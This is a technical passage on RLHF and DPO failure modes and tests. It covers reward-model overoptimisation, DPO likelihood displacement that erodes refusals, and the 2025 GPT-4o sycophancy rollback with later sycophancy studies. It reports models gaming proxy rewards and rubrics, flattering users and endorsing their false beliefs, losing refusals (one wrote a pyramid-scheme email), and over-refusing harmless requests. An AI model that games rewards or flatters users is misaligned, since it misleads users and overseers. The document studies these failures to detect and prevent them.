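Even the more varied ensemble failed when its members made the same mistake. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were lists, so an audit of the labels would have found no preference for lists to correct. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries also doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

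Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an ensemble helps. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67, and no number of additional judges brings the total above 2.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds one point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better. To tell the two cases apart, a team needs outside evidence, such as the correct answers to a set of questions.

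*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators and checked on school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it still rose while the share of correct solutions fell.

### Fresh comparisons during training

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that it has seen the kind of answer it has to score. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gains add up to

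R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra term, βd ln k, grows slowly. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL divergence. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

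The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the SFT model. This requires a team to keep the SFT checkpoint and every batch of comparisons. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had already overoptimised rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, so its prediction doesn't describe the approach that worked best.

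### Written criteria as the reward

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to replace the reward model with a rubric, or written list of criteria. The paper finds that a proxy's accuracy matters most among the best answers, because optimisation selects those. Criteria can in principle distinguish an excellent answer from a good one.

Rubrics can also produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to separate medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

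Their remedy removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. For the 8-billion model on science questions, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but it didn't prevent a large fall. The run without the remedy had peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping it there would have gained about 17 points, more than twice as much as the remedy did.

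A stronger training judge helps too, but it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. In one medical run from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three frontier models preferred the tuned model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the untuned model's answers on 78.4%. The tuned answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and very little went to criteria that penalised errors or padding. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric as new faults appear, much as a team would refresh a reward model.

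### The test: choose the checkpoint by an independent score

None of these remedies removes the peak reliably, so a team has to find it. It should save checkpoints throughout tuning, especially early in a DPO run, and generate answers from each to the same new prompts. A judge that played no part in training then compares these answers with the SFT model's. The team plots the win rate against KL divergence, which it can estimate from the log-ratios on each checkpoint's own answers, and adds the proxy reward for comparison. A hypothetical run might look like this:

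| Step | KL | Proxy reward | Win rate against SFT, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.1 | 57% |
| 400 | 9 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 600 | 15 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 800 | 24 | 2.4 | 55% |

Step 800 has the highest proxy reward, but step 400 has the highest win rate under the independent judge. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so steps 400 and 600 are effectively tied. The team should choose whichever has the lower KL divergence, because it has had less opportunity to exploit the reward. They should then measure that checkpoint again on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably a little too high.

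If an earlier checkpoint is clearly better than the one the team planned to release, the team should switch to it before releasing. If no checkpoint beats the SFT model, stopping training earlier won't help, and the fault probably lies in the reward or the preference data.

The judge should come from a different model family and should not have been trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same data as the reward models revealed less overoptimisation than one trained without it. If the model was trained with a rubric, at least one judge should score without it. A strong judge may be too expensive to run at every training step, but this test needs it for only a few checkpoints.

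The test can still fail when the judge has the same bias as the reward model. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias shifts the whole curve but leaves its peak in place. A bias towards something that tuning increases is more dangerous. If both the reward model and the judge favour lists, and lists become more common at every checkpoint, the win rate can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the wrong result look more certain.

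The team should therefore check the chosen checkpoint and its neighbours against evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences. Questions with known answers can reveal a loss of accuracy, and human raters can compare a sample of answers. It also helps to plot answer length and the share of answers containing lists on the same KL axis as the win rate. If either rises steeply where the win rate improves, the team should repeat the comparison with that feature held constant before trusting the peak.

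## Direct preference optimization that makes the preferred answer less likely

DPO can weaken the behaviour that its preference pairs are meant to teach. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models to prefer refusals when users made unsafe requests. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the time before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on prompts held back from training.

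OLMo refused less often because compliance was labeled the better answer in some of its training pairs. Here, a refusal was always chosen over an answer that complied. Razin and colleagues attribute the failure to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely on average even as the training loss falls.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives both answers in a pair a log-probability of −20, which is a probability of about 2 in a billion. After some training, the chosen answer is at −25 and the rejected one at −40. The DPO loss compares each answer with its starting value, so the chosen answer has changed by −5 and the rejected one by −20. At β = 0.1,

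loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (−5 − (−20))) = −ln σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20

The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20, but the chosen answer is now e^5, or about 148, times less likely. A run in which the chosen answer became 148 times more likely could have exactly the same loss:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −25 | −40 | 15 | 0.20 |
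| Only the rejected answer falls | −15 | −30 | 15 | 0.20 |

Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight, as the formulas in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) show. But both pushes change the same model parameters, so if the answers have much in common, the push against the rejected answer also lowers the chosen answer's log-probability. The loss doesn't prevent this because, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, training can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected answer ever less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one.

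If an exact sentence has a probability of 2 in a billion, lowering that probability barely changes how often the model writes it. The drop matters because similar answers, such as the same refusal in other words, may also become less likely. Other answers then become more likely, because probabilities have to add up to 1.

### Where the lost probability goes

To see which answers become more likely, Razin and colleagues first had models say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They trained on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

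The researchers call such a shift catastrophic because the probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. Other shifts were benign. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing.

The answer that gains probability can also change during training. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO, a related method, to prefer "No" to "Never", about half of its probability had moved to "Yes" after 25 steps. By step 100, nearly all of its probability was on a lower-case "no".

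This happens because of how a language model picks its next word. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each word it could write. It scores each word by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results, which is called an inner product. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list.

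In a made-up example with two numbers per word, the first number stands for denial and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is then (0, −1), so training reduces emphasis and leaves denial alone. One step of that size has these effects:

| Word | Its numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | −1 | 80% | 72% |
| Never | (3, 2) | −2 | 10% | 3% |
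| Yes | (−3, 0) | 0 | 10% | 25% |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 22 times as likely, as intended. But "Yes" has gained the most, because the update penalizes emphasis and "Yes" has none. "No" and "Never" both express denial, so denial cancels out of the difference between them, and the update does nothing to preserve it.

The actual values in Gemma-2B follow this pattern. The part of the difference between "No" and "Never" that points along "No" has a length of 0.16, and the part perpendicular to "No" has a length of 3.14. Training also changes the words' own lists, but Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, this change alone can't make the chosen word less likely, so the drop in its probability comes from moving the hidden embedding.

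### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how much a pair is likely to lower its own chosen answer. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

where ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ is the inner product and ‖H_c‖² is the inner product of H_c with itself. If H_c is (3, 1) and H_r is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If H_r is (−3, 0) instead, the score is −9 − 10 = −19. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's likelihood.

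To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores, for every model tested. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls, so a team can't rely on comparing the wording.

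The plain score depends on answer length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms. For filtering, the researchers therefore averaged over positions instead of summing. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training, but a different model will give different scores.

### Filtering the refusal pairs

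The refusal experiment produced many pairs with high scores. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a publicly available safety benchmark, the researchers sampled two answers from the model they were about to train. A second model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

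Both starting models refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and both answers declined in a sentence or two and offered other help. After DPO, Llama wrote the email. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another had the same effect as training it to prefer "No" over "Never".

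The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal. They compared this filtering with two alternatives. One added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen answer. The other used "gold" answers from a range of models, which people had labelled. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

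| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold answers | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three changes prevented the loss of refusals. Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen answers still became much less likely. A falling likelihood is therefore a warning sign, and the only way to tell whether it did harm is to check the answers the model generates after training.

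Another major drawback is that filtering discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Removing only the pairs with two refusals would not have been enough, because training only on pairs with two non-refusals reduced refusals just as much. The researchers did not test whether filtering by CHES score improves general instruction following.

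### Why some decline is expected

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the likelihood of chosen answers should fall under the usual recipe. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so the reference model already writes answers like them. For answers y drawn from the reference model,

average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to a model's answer probabilities lowers the average log-probability of answers sampled from the model before the change. For example, if a model shifts from a 50–50 split between two answers to 80–20, the first answer's log-probability rises by 0.47 and the second's falls by 0.92, an average change of −0.22.

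In the paper's experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen answers became less likely when SFT came first and stayed more likely than at the start when it didn't. SFT can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped it. The formula also doesn't limit how far the chosen answers' likelihood can fall or predict which answers become more likely.

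Small changes in wording can add up to a large fall in an answer's log-probability. If the chosen answer in the worked example had 100 tokens, a drop of 5 would mean that each token became only about 5% less likely on average. A shift towards phrasing the same refusal slightly differently could easily cause a drop that size.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability does damage when the answers that gain probability are worse. This is likely in mathematics, where few answers are correct and almost any shift away from them leads to an error. It is also likely when both answers in a pair share a behaviour the team wants to keep, because the comparison then does not favour keeping it.

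The likelihood of the chosen answers can fall whether a model ends up refusing too few requests or too many. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, ran SFT and then DPO on models from eight families, using a publicly available safety dataset. DPO made the models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests and lowered the quality of their answers. In Gemma-2, the model whose training curve they plotted, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell sharply.

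### Repairs, and whether current recipes need them

The simplest repair adds the SFT term from the refusal experiment, usually with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO − λ·log π_θ(y_c|x)

It stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely if λ is large enough, but it also pulls the model back towards imitating the chosen answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it selectively, using DPO on pairs whose answers received clearly different ratings, then SFT on the chosen answers of the other pairs. This beat ordinary DPO across three benchmarks with AI judges. However, ratings are a rough guide to how similar two answers are, because very different answers can get the same score.

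Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, instead penalises each answer separately for moving away from its likelihood under the reference model. In their tests, models trained with Suan were almost as safe as those trained with DPO, gave better answers and refused needlessly less often. They tuned Suan's settings but ran the competing methods with published defaults, which gave Suan an advantage.

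Another fix is to sample the pairs from the current model. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared four sources of pairs for training two Baichuan2 models in mathematics. When answers didn't come from the model being trained, the chosen ones were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from an older Qwen model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's solutions full marks.

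| Source of the pairs | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers from the current model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected answer from the current model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen answer from the current model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Neither answer from the current model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs from the current model came first in both columns, but on the larger model they beat pairs from elsewhere by less than a point. Yan and colleagues suggest that if the model would rarely write an answer, training soon drives that answer's probability close to zero. After that, the update mostly suppresses the rejected answer and does little to make the chosen one more likely.

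*More is Less* (2025) found the same advantage in safety training. On 10,000 prompts, models trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model, resisted attacks better than models trained on pairs that included answers from other models, even when those other models were stronger.

Sampling from the current model does not fully solve the problem, because Razin and colleagues' harmful pairs came from the current model too. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time will produce one refusal and one non-refusal in only 18% of pairs. Drawing eight answers per prompt instead of two raises the chance of getting at least one of each to 57%.

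Ai2's current recipe prioritizes a large contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, which *Olmo 3* (2025) reports was critical for gains from DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that nearly half of the recipe's pairs come from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B writes the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, so neither comes from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that contrast helps mainly by improving the chosen answers, whose quality matters more than that of the rejected ones. These findings are about overall performance, so they don't establish that high-contrast pairs prevent displacement.

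The effect persists in newer models, as the Gemma-2 result shows, and a similar one occurs in reinforcement learning with GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often became only slightly more likely, or less likely, during training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and again links the problem to wrong answers that resemble right ones. Developers who replace DPO with reinforcement learning therefore still need to check for this effect.

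### The test: two curves, new samples and the intended behaviour

A team should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately throughout training, on both the training pairs and held-out pairs. If the software logs DPO's implicit rewards instead, the team can divide them by β to get the change in log-probability. For example, a chosen reward of −0.5 at β = 0.1 means the log-probability has fallen by 5. Dividing the change by the number of tokens in the answer makes long and short answers comparable.

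Logging has to continue to the end of the run. *ACPO* (2026) applied DPO to a model that handles images and text, and the chosen reward rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000. The team should also make a separate plot for pairs whose two answers are of the same kind, since an average over all pairs can hide a steep fall in this group.

If the chosen answers become less likely, the team should find the prompts where their probability fell most, sample several answers to each from the models before and after DPO, and read them side by side. New wording with the same meaning is harmless. Reading the answers also catches failures that an automatic score can misrepresent. For example, at β = 0.01, DPO damaged Cherednichenko and Klypa's Llama model so badly that the success rate of attacks was no longer a useful measure of its safety.

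Whatever the curves look like, the team should measure the behaviour the pairs were meant to teach, on both the training prompts and new ones. The training prompts can expose this failure clearly, because a model that gets worse on examples it trained on has a fault in its training, not just trouble with unfamiliar requests. For refusals, the team should also test harmless requests, because the two safety experiments had opposite results.

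The team should stop the release if the intended behaviour clearly declines, but not if only the likelihood falls. To repair the decline, it should first try replacing pairs whose answers don't differ in that behaviour, by sampling more answers from the current model until some show the behaviour and others don't. If there are still too few pairs that differ, the team can filter by CHES score or add the SFT term, then repeat the training and all three checks.

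## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after good results in its usual tests. Within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had not caught this before release because it had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update in advance had liked it.

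### From release to rollback

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

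The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations, also sometimes made sycophancy worse, according to the company. OpenAI's account gives no reward weights and no results for the separate changes, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

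Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and those results looked good too.

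The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model, some of whom reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, calls that decision the biggest mistake.

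### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Across the two accounts, the company promised to:

- treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
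- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests
- put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists less sycophancy among the model's main advances. On *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, listed by the benchmark tracker Wizwand, lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 14.5, the standard GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 5.2, and the reasoning version scored 4. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early tests with real users.

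That October, OpenAI added a test set for emotional reliance on the model, which its release process had not covered in April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to provoke bad answers, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also from OpenAI, has similar ones. None of the Astra card's section headings on safety, health, hallucination or alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure it under another heading, but readers can't tell from the headings whether a bad result would stop a launch.

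An outside audit partly confirms the improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o during long conversations, but still substantial levels of both.

### When tuning increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when tuning will make a model agree with users' mistakes more often. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. The share of agreeing answers therefore becomes E[g·exp(r/β)]/Z. Subtracting the original share, E[g], leaves

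change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. The paper's formulas have β where the formulas here have 1/β.

If β is large, tuning is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then reduces to

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p)·gap/β

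where p is the share of agreeing answers before tuning and gap is their average reward minus that of the correcting answers. Under weak tuning, agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

OpenAI's changes could have been harmless separately and harmful together. In a made-up case, the main reward scores agreeing answers 0.4 lower than correcting ones, and a reward from thumbs votes scores agreeing answers 0.6 higher. Adding the thumbs reward at half weight makes the gap in total reward between agreeing and correcting answers −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. Halving the weight of the main reward, with no thumbs reward, makes the gap −0.2. With either change alone, tuning still discourages agreement. With both, the gap is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, and tuning starts to encourage it.

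Thumbs votes are also risky because the person who votes wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that case.

### Measuring the gap before training

The table shows the measurement for two invented prompts, with a reward model's scores for four answers of each kind. A real measurement would use many more answers, but here these represent everything the model might write.

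| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of agreeing answers | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 |
| Rewards of correcting answers | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Gap in average reward | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Agreement before tuning | 20% | 20% |
| Agreement at the optimum, β = 1 | 25% | 18% |
| Agreement at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 92% | 98% |

On the first prompt, the positive gap correctly predicts more agreement at both settings. On the second, the averages suggest that agreement will fall, and it does at β = 1. But at β = 0.1 the model almost always writes one particular agreeing answer, because that answer has the highest reward of all. A team should compare the highest rewards in each group as well as the averages, or calculate the average of exp(r/β) at the β it plans to use.

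Counting raters' votes is not a reliable way to estimate the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that the agreeing answer beats the correcting one. Suppose P is 60% in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average gap is −0.09 because the large negative value from the tenth pair outweighs the small positive values from the other nine.

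Shapira and colleagues found that the public reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. The reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers correctly predicted the direction of change in their best-of-n experiment, even though they had measured the gap on another model's answers. A model tuned by RLHF also endorsed more errors than its SFT version, but that comparison pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't show that the gap predicts the effect of RLHF on each prompt.

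The measurement's weakness is that the researchers told the model which position to take in each answer, and these answers may differ from the ones it would write without that instruction. A team can check this by sampling ordinary answers to some of the prompts and then sorting them by the position they take.

### The smallest correction

If the gap is positive, a team can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement:

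λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. For the first prompt in the table, λ is 0.31 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 0.1. The second prompt needs no penalty at β = 1 but a penalty of 0.54 at β = 0.1, so a penalty chosen in a trial run with a high β could be too small for a real run with a lower one.

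With this penalty, agreement on both prompts returns to 20%, its level before tuning. The resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned model of any policy that doesn't increase agreement, so it should preserve as much as possible of what tuning was meant to teach. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the model had before tuning.

A separate penalty for each prompt would take too many resources, so the researchers suggest a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This requires a way to identify those prompts and a detector that can tell agreement from correction. Detection is hard when a response supports a belief indirectly, for instance by mentioning only the evidence in its favour, and optimisation will push the model towards whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

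The researchers have not tested their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### Four kinds of test, and how current models do

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. The main tests make different comparisons.

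| Test | What the team compares | Sign of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | The same question with and without the user's view | The answer moves towards that view |
| Pushback | The model's answer before and after the user disputes it | The model gives up a correct answer |
| Praise for weak work | Feedback on the same work when the user likes it and when the user doesn't | The praise follows the user's opinion |
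| Long conversation | Early and late turns, or answers with and without memory | Agreement grows |

A stated-opinion test needs the version without an opinion because a model may get the question wrong even when the user hasn't stated a view. Other habits can also look like sycophancy, such as a tendency to favour whichever claim comes last, which will seem like siding with the user when the user's claim is last. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) deals with this by presenting two claims as a neutrally worded bet between the user and a friend, then repeating the test with flipped versions of the claims.

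In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest recent test of this kind. They described 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, to 102 models from 17 companies. They told each model which way the user was leaning, then repeated the question with the opposite leaning. All 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The researchers found no significant change in this tendency since 2024.

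Models do better on pushback tests, which check whether they abandon a correct answer when challenged. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that the tendency to do so had largely disappeared from newer models. But persistent users can still get models to accept false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

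Personal context can also increase sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) examined this using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles, which summarise what a model knows about a user, had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory, and it means tests on conversations without user context can underestimate the sycophancy regular users see.

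Long conversations are also hard to summarise in one number. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour differed greatly from turn to turn. A model that agrees a little throughout and one that gives in completely at the end can get the same score. When the researchers repeated their test on the same API endpoint (the address through which programs use a model) two months later, the results reversed. A team that builds on another company's model therefore has to repeat its tests regularly.

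Conversations with real users show where sycophancy remains. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These two subjects have few agreed answers, so a benchmark of factual questions would miss most of this sycophancy.

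### Is flattery growing?

In November 2026, Губайловский reported on Queen and Zou's study in a Russian article titled *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). The study's results are more mixed than that headline.

Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to each effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

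One of those three was praise that follows the user's preference, and the headline is based on it. But 6 of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the one about abandoning correct answers. Newer models are better at defending a fact but worse at judging a user's work independently of the user's opinion of it. Developers can easily train the first skill because a program can check answers against a known correct one. That may explain the difference, though the study doesn't test this.

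Conlon and Schwardmann's flat trend doesn't contradict this result, because they counted arguments about a decision, not praise for a piece of work. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences.

### Why an A/B test can approve a sycophantic model

Users often prefer the sycophantic answer. Cheng (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so an A/B test would have recorded the sycophancy as an improvement. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, says that users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic (Stanford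 University, 2026).

Another problem with OpenAI's A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the company had just added to the reward. A model trained to win those votes should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better, so the votes could not serve as an independent check.

Conlon and Schwardmann found contrary evidence. In their main experiment, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a decision. They then made it either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The two results are compatible, because people may like the current amount of sycophancy without wanting more. Cheng's participants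 compared a sycophantic model with one that resisted flattery, while the ordinary chatbot in this experiment was already sycophantic.

The same experiment suggests that sycophantic advice can still be useful. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the convergence shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from no effect, but users rated that chatbot almost as highly.

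Users may also mark a model down for the wrong part of the behaviour. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, from the University of Florida, describes a study in which people noticed when a chatbot complimented them too much. Many found it more authentic when it dropped the compliments but still shifted its opinions towards theirs. A developer who responds to complaints about flattery could therefore end up with a model that sounds neutral but agrees just as much.

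### Separating sycophancy from agreement and tact

A model should agree with a user who is right, so a low rate of agreement isn't a good target. The test needs matching questions in which the user suggests the correct answer, and challenges in which the user points out a real mistake. A model that always contradicts the user, or never changes its answer, will fail these.

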